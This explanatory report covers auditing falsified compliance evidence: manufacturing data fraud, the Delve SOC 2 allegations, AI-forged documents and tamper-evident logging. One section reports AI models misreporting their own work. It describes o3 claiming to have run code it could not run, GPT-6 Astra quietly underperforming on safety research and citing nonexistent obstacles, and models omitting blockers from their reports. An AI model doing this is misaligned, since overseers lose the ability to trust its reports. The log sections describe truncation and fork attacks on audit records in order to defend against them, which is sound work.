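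The Sapa investigators nearly missed the changes made by hand. After NASA's inspector general issued a subpoena in 2013, the company supplied black-and-white scans, on which the wrong-coloured ink did not show. In 2014 the investigators asked for the originals, and Sapa's own lawyers noticed the colours while collecting them. Balius did not mention the computer changes when the lawyers interviewed him, and his laboratory went on altering results until the following year. An AI auditor who accepts a spreadsheet exported from a log may likewise lose the edit history that would have revealed the tampering.

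Employees at Sapa reported the falsification more than once, but failed to stop it. One employee found the altered forms and took them to Balius, who was conducting an internal audit of the plant and was by then altering results himself. The employee later went to the quality manager, who answered that new software would soon prevent the plant manager from making changes by hand. In July 2014 a laboratory technician emailed the head of the main plant that tests were being faked daily, and predicted being fired if the quality managers saw the email. The head of the plant told the quality manager to speak to the technician.

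Mitsubishi Electric interviewed about 160 employees after the misconduct was discovered, and at least a fifth had known about it, according to Jiji Press' report on the president's resignation, *三菱電社長が引責辞任表明 「組織的な不正」認める*. All three group-wide checks had gone through the ordinary chain of command, so employees would have had to confess to their own managers or inform on them.

The managers had their own reasons not to ask. Testers told them that staff mathematically converted the room-temperature readings into the standard ones, and the factory told visiting customers the same. One quality manager doubted that such a conversion could work, but told the committee that investigating it might have made the problem bigger.

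### Causes, and whether they are Japanese

Kobe Steel and Mitsubishi Electric both explained their falsified data by saying that their factories had promised things they could not reliably make or test. Kobe's plants took orders without checking whether their processes could meet the specification, and then had to keep output up and deliver on time. Quality staff were too close to production. In Kobe's aluminium and copper business, the same department ran the inspections and was supposed to check them. Employees also came to believe that narrowly missing a specification was acceptable if the product was safe and the customer had not complained.

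Falsification became expensive to stop once it was established. By Kobe Steel's account, the affected products made up several percent of annual sales, which made the misconduct hard to admit. Two directors had taken part in it before their promotion and then said nothing to the board. Another executive learned of it in April 2017 and decided to phase it out.

Many cases of falsified manufacturing data are Japanese, though the problem may not be peculiar to Japan. The building-materials company Asahi Kasei found manipulated data in 360 of 3,052 piling projects (International Business Times' *Japanese steelmaker ordered to reveal extent of inspection data manipulation*). In March 2025, the engineering group Kanadevia published an update on misconduct it had already disclosed in its marine engine business. Its later investigation report included further cases, such as bridge welders who lacked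 adequate qualifications.

The Sapa case is good evidence against the idea that this kind of falsification is distinctively Japanese. An American company falsified results for 19 years, and its Oregon plant had many of the conditions that Kobe Steel blamed for its own falsification: pressure to ship, editable data, and managers who stayed put for decades. Sapa's plant manager had joined the plant in 1968 and ran it from about 1986 to 2009. The clearest difference is that he and Balius received bonuses tied partly to production, about $170,000 and $51,000 over the course of the schemes, whereas the Japanese companies' explanations emphasize deadlines, habit and loyalty to the factory. The Volkswagen and AOG cases show that falsification happens in Europe too.

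Famous cases cannot show whether falsification is more common in Japan, because Japanese companies often publish a long committee report after a scandal. Mitsubishi Electric's is about 290 pages, whereas an American company that settles quietly with one customer leaves no such public record.

Mitsubishi Electric's Japanese customers often left the tests vague in their contracts, while foreign customers negotiated them line by line, and this local custom seems to have contributed to the problem. The Nagasaki factory skipped a spray test for leaks partly because drying the units afterwards was a nuisance. It told a foreign customer so, explained that it had already checked for leaks during development, and got the customer's agreement to drop the test. With Japanese customers, it dropped the test without asking and wrote "good" on the certificate.

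### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The remedy with the most direct support is to compare certificates with the raw data behind them, which is how Kobe Steel discovered its own falsification. This applies the auditor's test for occurrence to measurements. A senior person at each of Kobe's aluminium and copper plants now compares every certificate with the source data before the metal leaves. The comparison has to cover individual customers' specifications. Kobe's 2016 check looked at compliance with legal and public standards, but most of the trouble was with what customers had ordered. Someone from outside the company also needs to be involved. Staff at one Kobe plant interfered with the 2017 inspection, and the company then handed the inquiry to independent lawyers.

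Direct instrument capture goes further by removing the person who types in the result. The testing machine sends its reading to a database that supplies the certificate, and staff cannot change either record without leaving a trace. Kobe Steel's *Notice on the Receipt of the Final Opinion of the Independent Quality* (2019) reported plans to automate about 1,800 testing machines by the end of the 2020 financial year, with restricted access and an edit history for the databases. Sapa also automated its tensile tests.

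This should work against the kind of alteration that Sapa and Kobe staff made, but the published evidence mostly shows that the companies installed the equipment. The committee that supervised Kobe's reforms visited three sites, heard the company's explanations and judged the work to be on schedule. That is weaker evidence than a count of false certificates before and after the reforms. Sapa's quality manager expected new software to end manual changes to results, but laboratory staff could still edit results in the software, and thousands of changes followed. A database also cannot show whether a technician cut the sample properly. If an AI company's evaluation software writes directly to storage that the auditor controls, nobody can improve the scores afterwards, but the company can still choose an unrepresentative model to test.

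The evidence for separating the tester from the certifier is weaker. Kobe's steel and welding businesses had adopted industry guidelines that require independent quality assurance, but its aluminium and copper business had not. In aluminium and copper, misconduct typically involved several departments and lasted more than five years. In steel it was mostly the work of individuals, and the company found none in welding. The comparison favours separation, but the aluminium and copper business had also struggled for years to contribute to group profits, and that pressure could explain some of the difference.

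Indirect but persuasive evidence supports unannounced checks. Sapa's laboratory slowed its machines before visits, which it could not have done without notice. The Nagasaki factory did carry out the proper spray test for one customer that actively audited it.

A customer can also retest the product itself, and doesn't need many samples. If 4% of batches fall short, as Kobe's figures suggest, a customer who retests 50 batches at random has an 87% chance of picking at least one bad batch, and one who retests 75 has a 95% chance. But retesting won't reveal a false record if the product is good. A program had written the certificates for Mitsubishi Electric's air conditioners, yet when the company recalculated the performance of those it had sold over the previous ten years, every unit met its rated capacity.

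## Compliance evidence fabricated with generative AI

Generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound on request, can write the minutes of a meeting about fabricated readings, the emails that led up to the meeting and the incident report that resulted from it. The program at Mitsubishi Electric's Nagasaki factory could fill a certificate with plausible readings, but it could not have written any of these documents.

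### What generative AI changes

Forging each document used to take time and skill. Sapa's plant manager altered forms with a pen and correction fluid, and AOG's director doctored certificates for aircraft parts. The work also grew faster than the number of documents, because each forged document had to agree with all the others. A file of 20 documents contains 190 pairs that could contradict each other. For example, an invented safety review might list someone who was on holiday that week, or cite a test that finished a day after the review.

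Auditors could once look for contradictions in a file and take some reassurance from awkward details that few forgers would bother to invent, such as a long quarrel over who should pay for a retest. A language model can produce a whole file that is internally consistent, including such details, at very little cost.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of honest companies' files are consistent when an auditor cross-checks them, compared with 20% of forged files. If the two kinds of file are equally common, a consistent file is 4.5 times as likely to come from an honest company as from a forger. If AI raises the forgers' figure to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and consistency is almost no evidence of honesty. Agreement with records that the forger can't write, such as a bank's direct reply or a log kept by a second party, remains as strong evidence as before.

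People already use AI this way for small frauds. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught in September, up from none a year earlier. AppZen stands to gain if customers worry about this kind of fraud, and its figure excludes forgeries it missed.

### The accusations against Delve

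The best-known case of supposed AI fabrication in compliance concerns Delve, a startup founded in 2023 by Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar. Delve sold software that it said used AI to get companies through security reviews quickly. It mainly helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which a certified public accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data. In a "Type II" report, the accountant also tests whether the protections worked over a period of months. Delve's clients included AI companies such as Lovable, and an AI auditor who asks about security can expect to receive a SOC 2 report.

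In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve clients to say that the company had left a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver (2026) published detailed accusations in March 2026 in the Substack post *Delve*. DeepDelver worked for a client and had compared notes with people at other clients, though Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers.

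DeepDelver admits that their company knowingly adopted policies describing security it did not have, and kept quiet when it sent false answers to a prospective customer. The admission makes the account more credible in one way, because it embarrasses DeepDelver, but the conduct it describes also gives DeepDelver a reason to blame Delve.

DeepDelver searched the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports for one sentence about software that scans devices and found it in 493. Most coverage says that 493 of the reports were nearly identical, which is a stronger claim than the search supports. The shared sentence is good evidence of a common template, but many honest reports also start from one.

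DeepDelver found that all 259 Type II reports in the leak said certain controls were not tested because the client had had no security incidents and no significant changes to key people's roles. The sentence about incidents was missing the same verb in every report. For the cybersecurity insurance control, all 259 gave a result about incidents instead of insurance. Even if each client had only a one-in-fifty chance of changing a key role during its review period, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 259 did so would be about 0.5%.

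DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's verdict, the tests and the results, although the client had not yet supplied a signature, a description of its business or a diagram of its systems. The platform offered clients ready-made evidence to accept with a click, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened, ten standard risks and three practice security incidents. By DeepDelver's account, Delve marked some employees' training, background checks and laptop security as complete when those employees had done nothing.

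### Delve's answer and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company issued reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and issued the final versions, using templates the auditors had provided. It called the board minutes and policies "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for correcting them.

This defence is partly reasonable. The leaked reports were drafts, so they can't show what an auditor later checked or changed. Shared templates explain why so many companies listed the same controls, but not why they had the same results. Delve's own description of the process puts the draft report before the auditor's tests, so if the draft already included results, the auditor would start with a written conclusion and have to overturn it if the tests disagreed. The auditors' working papers would settle most of these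 questions, because they should show who tested what, and when.

In a second, more contrite reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown fast and fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits, and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also blamed the leak on an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and copied internal data, although in December Kaushik had told clients that human error had made the spreadsheet public. Both accounts could be true, and neither suggests that the leaked drafts came from outside Delve.

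The startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Kocalar called this "parting ways", but Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced that they were moving to competitors. Y Combinator and these customers had reputations to protect, and their decisions are not findings of fraud.

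IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability could fall on the companies that relied on flawed certificates. One of Delve's clients, the software company Scape, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve. That may well be right, since a worthless certificate does not prove that the product behind it is bad, as with Kobe Steel's metal.

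The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, had anticipated the wider problem. In February 2026, before DeepDelver's post, the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted accountant Terry O'Brien on cheap SOC 2 reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". In April, the journal's *SOC engagements* described the ethical risks for accountants who have business arrangements with a software vendor while they examine that vendor's customers.

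In May the AICPA told its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, how to look for copied SOC 2 reports. The guidance does not name Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm's work does not meet professional standards if its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical from client to client. The AICPA is also revising SOC 2 itself. Comments on the proposed trust services criteria are due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), and a separate proposal deals with how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

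### How much of it was AI?

Generative AI probably played little part in the Delve case. DeepDelver calls Delve's product "practically devoid of any real AI" and describes it as a pack of templates with forms to click through. Delve disputes this and points to more than 600 automated tests. But the central documents look like copies with the names changed, which could have been made in any word processor. The same missing verb recurs across the reports, which would be surprising if a modern language model had written each one separately.

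The one part of the story that involves AI is a Delve tool that answered the long security questionnaires large customers send their suppliers. It answered about 70% of the questions for DeepDelver's company, which Kaushik cites in the product's favour. According to DeepDelver, the tool drew on the template policies, so its answers to the customer falsely stated that the company managed its employees' devices centrally, regularly practised restoring its backups, and had undergone 200 hours of testing by friendly hackers. Because the tool had summarised the false policies correctly, anyone who compared its answers with the policies would have found that they agreed.

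The case is therefore a poor guide to what AI forgery will look like. DeepDelver found the template by searching for repeated sentences. That search would have found nothing if a language model had written a new report for each client, though the reports could have been just as empty.

### Forgery and carelessness

A clearer example of suspected AI forgery comes from US government contracting, where an appeals board found that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). A legal expert told Robles that the government is "fully unprepared for how bad" AI-driven procurement fraud will get. The board's finding is tentative, but it is often easier to show that a financial document is false than to show what software made it, and for most purposes an auditor only needs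 to show that it is false.

People also hand over false documents that they believe to be true. In July 2025, the Australian government published a review by Deloitte, one of the largest accounting firms, of a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a university researcher, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. That October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to repay part of its A$440,000 fee. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI. The government said that the recommendations had not changed.

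Nobody has suggested that Deloitte meant to deceive its client. The simplest explanation is that somebody used a language model's output without checking it. An invented reference looks the same whether its author was dishonest or careless, but an auditor should respond differently to each. A forger chooses what to falsify and tries to hide it, so one proven forgery casts doubt on everything else from the same person, especially the documents that helped the forger most. Careless errors can appear anywhere, including where they don't help the company. The auditor can estimate how common they are by checking a random sample, and can ask who was supposed to review the text.

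A company that keeps submitting AI-written procedures without reading them is harder to classify, because it may not know that any particular statement is false but has stopped checking.

### AI systems that misreport their own work

With AI agents, a false statement may come from the system under audit without any person intending it. Agents usually write a summary of what they did after finishing a task, and the summary often ends up in the log.

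The research organisation Transluce documented an early example in April 2025, in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it gave the user a large number and said it had tested the number and found it was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, the model blamed a copying mistake. Transluce suggested that this happened partly because the model no longer had access to its earlier reasoning when it answered follow-up questions. If so, a model asked how it reached a result may present a guess as a memory.

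Models have become far more capable since then, but the problem persists. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without disclosing it. Staff had noticed the model dropping working solutions and citing nonexistent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown practically no difference.

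The weaker work coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, which included things like teaching a model to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. A refusal would also have left an accurate record. Instead, readers of the output got a false report of honest effort and had no easy way to tell it was false. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find its exact cause.

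No one could have seen a gap of six percentage points in a single transcript, because the model failed most of the items under either description. If the items are independent, a tester needs roughly 490 of them under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. An auditor who reads only a few logs, however carefully, will probably miss it.

Omissions are a milder version of the same fault. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make these omissions much rarer. So the reliability of an agent's report depends partly on the harness, and an auditor can't assume that results from Codex apply to the same model in another company's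 software.

An auditor should check an agent's statement that it ran the tests and they passed. The evidence to check is the test software's output, preferably from a log that the agent cannot edit.

### Can people or software recognise AI documents?

Some people are very good at recognizing AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked readers to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. The majority vote of five experienced users of language models was wrong about only one article, while readers who seldom used them did little better than guessing.

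Software can also detect AI-generated text well. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages of many kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and the best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero. Text from newer models may be harder to recognise than text from those of 2025, and neither study used audit evidence. A log entry or a filled-in form has much less style to judge than an article.

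When forgeries are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 documents through a detector, and ten of them are AI forgeries. If the detector catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag nine forgeries and about 20 other documents, so more than two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong.

That calculation wrongly assumes that honest companies write every document without AI. If 300 of the honest documents are policies and summaries that staff drafted with AI and then checked, a perfect detector will flag all 300. It will also pass every forgery that a person wrote without AI. A detector identifies how a document was written, but an auditor needs to know whether it is true. A flag can justify a closer look at board minutes that the company says a secretary took during the meeting, but it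 is weak evidence against a policy manual.

### Content credentials

Another approach is to mark genuine files when somebody creates them. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and its marks are known as content credentials. A credential works much like the signed log entries described earlier:

1. The camera or program that makes a file writes a list of statements about it, such as the device, the time, and whether AI produced any of it.
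2. It computes a hash of the file's contents and adds this to the list.
3. It signs the list with a private key, and attaches a certificate that identifies the holder of the key.
4. A program that later edits the file can add its own signed list, which refers back to the earlier one.

Like any valid signature, a valid credential does not show that the signed statements are true. A camera can sign a genuine photograph of a forged certificate. The signing device can also have faults. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its credential service after a user showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it had not taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates.

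A missing credential proves very little, because most business software still doesn't add them. Screenshots don't preserve credentials, many websites and messaging services drop them when processing a file, and a forger can remove them. A missing credential is suspicious only if the auditor knows that the source signs everything it issues. If Sapa's outside laboratory had signed its results, and the customers had expected a signature, the plant could not have changed a 5 to an 8 without someone noticing. But if the audited company holds the signing key, it can sign records it has fabricated.

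### What an auditor can do

The most useful step is to take data directly from the system that produced them. An auditor who wants to know which employees have access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can ask for a read-only account on the access-control system and run the query personally. A screenshot or exported spreadsheet is a poor substitute, since AI can now fabricate either in seconds. According to the Journal of Accountancy's February article, software vendors have made this easier with tools that can connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically. The auditor still has to check that the connection exists. DeepDelver claims most of Delve's "integrations" were just places to upload screenshots.

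Where one vendor or audit firm serves many clients, the next best check is to compare the clients' reports. The AICPA suggests that peer reviewers select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners in a firm and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. Since AI can vary the wording, reviewers should concentrate on details that ought to differ between companies, such as the risks, sample sizes and exceptions. A set of reports is suspicious if none of them mentions a lost customer or a change of manager, however well each one reads. One company's auditor will rarely have access to other companies' confidential reports, so these comparisons fall mostly to audit firms, professional bodies and regulators.

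An auditor can also ask to see a control work, a test that generated paperwork doesn't help the company pass. In the email case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the auditor could have the agent try to send a harmless test file to an outside address without approval and watch whether the gateway blocks it. For backups, the auditor can pick a file and a date on the spot and ask the staff to restore the file from that date. For a board meeting, the auditor can ask two of the directors separately what they argued about.

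A live test shows only whether a control works on the day of the test. A company with enough warning can switch the control on for the visit, much as Sapa's laboratory slowed its machines when auditors came. The auditor should therefore choose the time of the test and the example to be tested without giving notice, and use data from the source systems to check whether the same control was working in earlier months.

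## How append-only and hash-chained logs reveal tampering

Sapa's lawyers noticed the altered test forms because of the colour of the ink, but an edited line in a text file looks just like an original one. An auditor who receives an AI agent's log for last March therefore needs another way to tell whether anyone has rewritten it since. Many systems keep an append-only log, in which software adds new entries and never changes old ones. This restricts only that software, so someone with access to the file can still edit it directly. Hashes can reveal that such an edit was made, although they cannot prevent it.

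### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, each entry comes with a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros.

Real systems use a function like SHA-256, but a toy hash is easier to check by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new entry's content, and keep the remainder after division by 97. If the four entries are the numbers 12, 35, 8 and 50, and the starting value is 0, the log looks like this:

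| Entry | Content | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 31 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 35 | 31 × 12 + 35 = 407 | 19 |
| 3 | 8 | 31 × 19 + 8 = 597 | 15 |
| 4 | 50 | 31 × 15 + 50 = 515 | 30 |

An auditor repeats each calculation and compares the result with the stored hash. Suppose somebody changes entry 2 from 35 to 36.

- If the editor leaves the hashes alone, entry 2 fails its check, because the calculation now gives 20 and the log says 19. Entries 3 and 4 still pass.
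- If the editor changes entry 2's hash to 20, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails, because it now gives 46 instead of 15.
- If the editor changes entry 3's hash to 46 as well, entry 4 fails, because it gives 21 instead of 30.
- If the editor also changes entry 4's hash to 21, every check passes.

No one can now detect the edit from the log alone, but anyone who wrote down the old final hash of 30 can easily detect it by comparing that hash with the new one.

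One retained hash is enough to protect everything before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different logs can end in the same hash only if someone has broken the hash function. Suppose two logs of equal length differ but share a final hash. Consider the last step at which the two calculations have different inputs. Every later step matches and the final hashes are the same, so the outputs of that step must be equal, and someone has found two inputs with the same hash. Finding such a pair is easy with the toy function, which has only 97 possible results, but not with SHA-256.

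### What a chain misses

An editor can avoid the recalculation by removing entries from the end. Without entry 4, the toy log stops at a hash of 15, and all three remaining checks pass. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and note that an intruder would want to delete the latest entries because those record the break-in. An AI company that has just had an incident would have a similar motive to delete its latest entries.

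The newest entry is the easiest to change. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) simulated a log of 10,000 actions by an AI agent and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone exposed every edit except the one to the final entry. Each entry in their design stores the hash of the entry before it, so no other entry held a hash of the final one. The toy log also stores each entry's own hash, which would expose a careless edit to entry 4, but the editor would only have to update that one hash to hide the change.

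Someone who controls the whole file can recompute the entire chain very quickly. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a logging library that writes 100,000 chained entries in about four seconds on one processor core. To detect a rebuilt chain, the auditor needs either proof that depends on a secret the forger doesn't have or a hash stored where the forger can't change it.

### Keys that the machine erases

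Researchers in the 1990s worked on the secret. They had in mind a machine that behaves properly until an intruder takes it over, and they wanted to protect the entries from before the break-in. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this goal. The best-known design is by Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, and leaving out its encryption, it works as follows:

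1. Before logging starts, the logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine somewhere else.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain. It then uses the current key to compute a message authentication code (MAC) for the latest hash. A MAC is like a hash that nobody can compute or check without the key.
3. The machine hashes the key to produce the next key, and erases the old one.

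Each entry's MAC uses a key made by hashing the previous key, and the hash cannot feasibly be reversed. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot work out the earlier ones, so any change to the first 500 entries will leave MACs that do not match. The trusted machine still has the original key, from which it can derive all the others and check every entry. However, an intruder who arrives after the logging machine has written an entry but before it has updated the key can forge that entry.

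The intruder can still delete entries but can't replace them. To make deletion harder to hide, the machine ends each log with a closing entry and then erases the last key. A log without a closing entry is suspicious, and the intruder can't forge one at an earlier point in the log.

Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses in this design. First, while the log is still open, the trusted machine has no record of how long it should be, so an intruder can cut off its end without detection. Second, an intruder can deceive anyone who checks the log before the trusted machine has received all of it. Suppose the trusted machine has entries up to number 400, and an intruder breaks in at number 500. The intruder can rewrite the entries in between and rebuild the chain, but can't produce their MACs. If the checker asks the trusted machine to verify only the latest MAC, the check passes because the intruder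 has the current key. The trusted machine detects the forgery only when it receives the full log and checks each MAC in turn.

One way to detect the deletion of recent entries is to combine each new signature into a single running signature for the whole log and discard the separate ones. An intruder would need the discarded signatures to remove those entries from the running signature, so a shortened log fails verification.

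These methods help against someone who gains access after logging has started, such as an AI agent that reaches its own log files halfway through a task or an engineer who breaks into the logging machine after an incident. They do much less against a dishonest operator, who can keep a copy of the first key on the day logging starts and forge any entry later. In an email reproduced in the mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey acknowledged that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

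### Merkle trees

An auditor who suspects the operator needs to keep a hash where the operator can't change it. Storing the hash is easy, but checking an early entry against it in a plain chain takes a lot of work. If the auditor holds the millionth hash and wants to confirm that entry 1,000 belongs to the chain, the operator has to provide data about all 999,000 later entries, and the auditor has to work through them.

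A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

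In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built such a system and tested it on 80 million events. A proof that one event was in the log took 3 KB, compared with about 800 MB for a hash chain. Their software could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor kept the root hash from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, and the auditor hashes the old root together with it. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of less convenient lengths need only a few more hashes.

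Inclusion proofs suit confidential logs because the auditor can check that one entry is in the log without seeing the others. The auditor should choose which entries to see, though, because an operator who must produce entry 48,213 on request has less opportunity to pick favorable entries than one who chooses the sample.

When a log has an odd number of entries, some implementations pair the last one with a copy of itself. A log with the entries A, B and C then has the same root as one with A, B, C and C, so the root doesn't determine the number of entries. The operator can prevent this ambiguity by signing the number of entries along with the root.

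In the Flight Recorder test, adding a Merkle tree raised detection of edits and deletions from 90% to 100%, because the tree already held a hash of the final entry. This improvement depends on the attacker not altering the tree. An operator who can rebuild a chain can also rebuild a tree, so both need a safeguard outside the operator's control.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's database on 3 May. The operator's two logs are identical up to that date, but only one includes the deletion. The operator shows that log to the customer and the other to the auditor. Each log has a valid chain, tree and signature.

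Bindschaedler and colleagues created forks like this at ten positions. Neither the chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of them, because each branch was internally consistent. When they had already published the original log's roots, a comparison with those roots exposed all ten.

The general remedy is for the operator to issue checkpoints, which are signed statements of the log's latest hash or root at a given time, and for a witness outside the operator's control to keep or co-sign them. Before co-signing a checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof, which shows that the log has only been added to since the last checkpoint the witness signed. The operator can't provide that proof for a log that has lost its entry for 3 May, so the witness won't co-sign the altered log, and the auditor rejects any version without the witness's signature.

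An operator could still deceive an auditor by colluding with the witness. Using several independent witnesses reduces this risk, and Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They also want whoever submits an event to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, so that the submitter and the operator can't later agree to change it. They point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint can tamper with the entries under it.

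Logs can also be used to check one another. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines exchange their latest hashes and record the ones they receive. If the agent in Zhao's email case exchanged hashes with the mail gateway every hour, hiding a change to the agent's log would require changing the gateway's log too. This would help only if the firm did not control both logs.

A checkpoint cannot reveal changes the operator made before issuing it. With daily checkpoints, the operator has up to a day to alter the records of an incident. The operator may also delay a checkpoint to gain more time, so someone has to check that each one arrives on schedule. A late checkpoint shows the auditor which hours to examine, though it does not prove tampering.

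The auditor may be the simplest witness for an AI audit. The company could email each hourly SHA-256 hash to the auditor, and a year of them is only about 280 KB. But this protects only entries written after the emails begin. An auditor who starts in November and wants to examine records from March has to rely on checkpoints that someone else kept.

### Timestamps

Timestamping services were an early form of outside checkpoint. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of AI agents' work, traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's research on timestamping digital documents. Haber and Stornetta worried that the service itself might issue a backdated certificate, so they proposed that each certificate include a hash of earlier ones. The service then could not insert a certificate later without creating a mismatch with the others.

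Many timestamps now follow the RFC 3161 standard. The operator sends a hash of the document to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the result and sends it back. The authority never sees the document itself. A valid timestamp shows that data with this hash existed by that time, so a log with a valid March timestamp can't have been made up in April.

A timestamp does not rule out a fork, because an operator can get valid timestamps for two versions of a log, and the timestamping authority has no duty to compare them.

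*Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, would obtain checkpoints from "qualified" providers under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. EU law then presumes that the data are intact, which is useful in a dispute. An auditor with the log and checkpoints can verify only that no entry has disappeared since it entered the log, so *Mandato* goes too far in claiming that the auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator.

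### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

Web security provides the best evidence that public logs can work at scale. A browser connecting to a bank's website relies on a certificate from one of many certificate authorities, any of which could issue a false certificate. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public Merkle logs that several organisations run. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same idea to the actions of AI agents, reports that these logs now protect billions of certificates.

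In 2015 Google used the logs to find certificates for its domain that Symantec had issued without permission. In 2021 one wrong bit, probably from a hardware fault, left one of DigiCert's logs permanently inconsistent with its published root. The 2021 incident suggests that detection works, but it also shows that a log can break by accident, so an auditor who finds a broken log should consider that possibility before alleging fraud.

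Certificate Transparency has two advantages that AI logs lack. Major browsers reject certificates without evidence that they were logged, so certificate authorities can't easily opt out. Certificates are also public, so a website's owner can search the logs for false ones in its name, while an AI company's customers can't search a confidential agent log for actions that affected them. Outsiders can at most verify that old entries haven't been altered or removed.

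The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, has a working group called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) that extends the approach to other products. A supplier signs a statement, such as a test report for a piece of software, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against a registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt proving that it is in the log. The supplier sends the statement and receipt to the customer, who can check both without contacting the service.

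An AI developer could record evaluation reports and hashes of model versions in such a log, making it hard to quietly replace a bad report with a better one. The main burden is likely to be organisational, since one party has to run the log and another has to monitor it. The log adds little protection if the developer runs it. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) puts it, a log controlled by the operator "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

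### Blockchains and their cost

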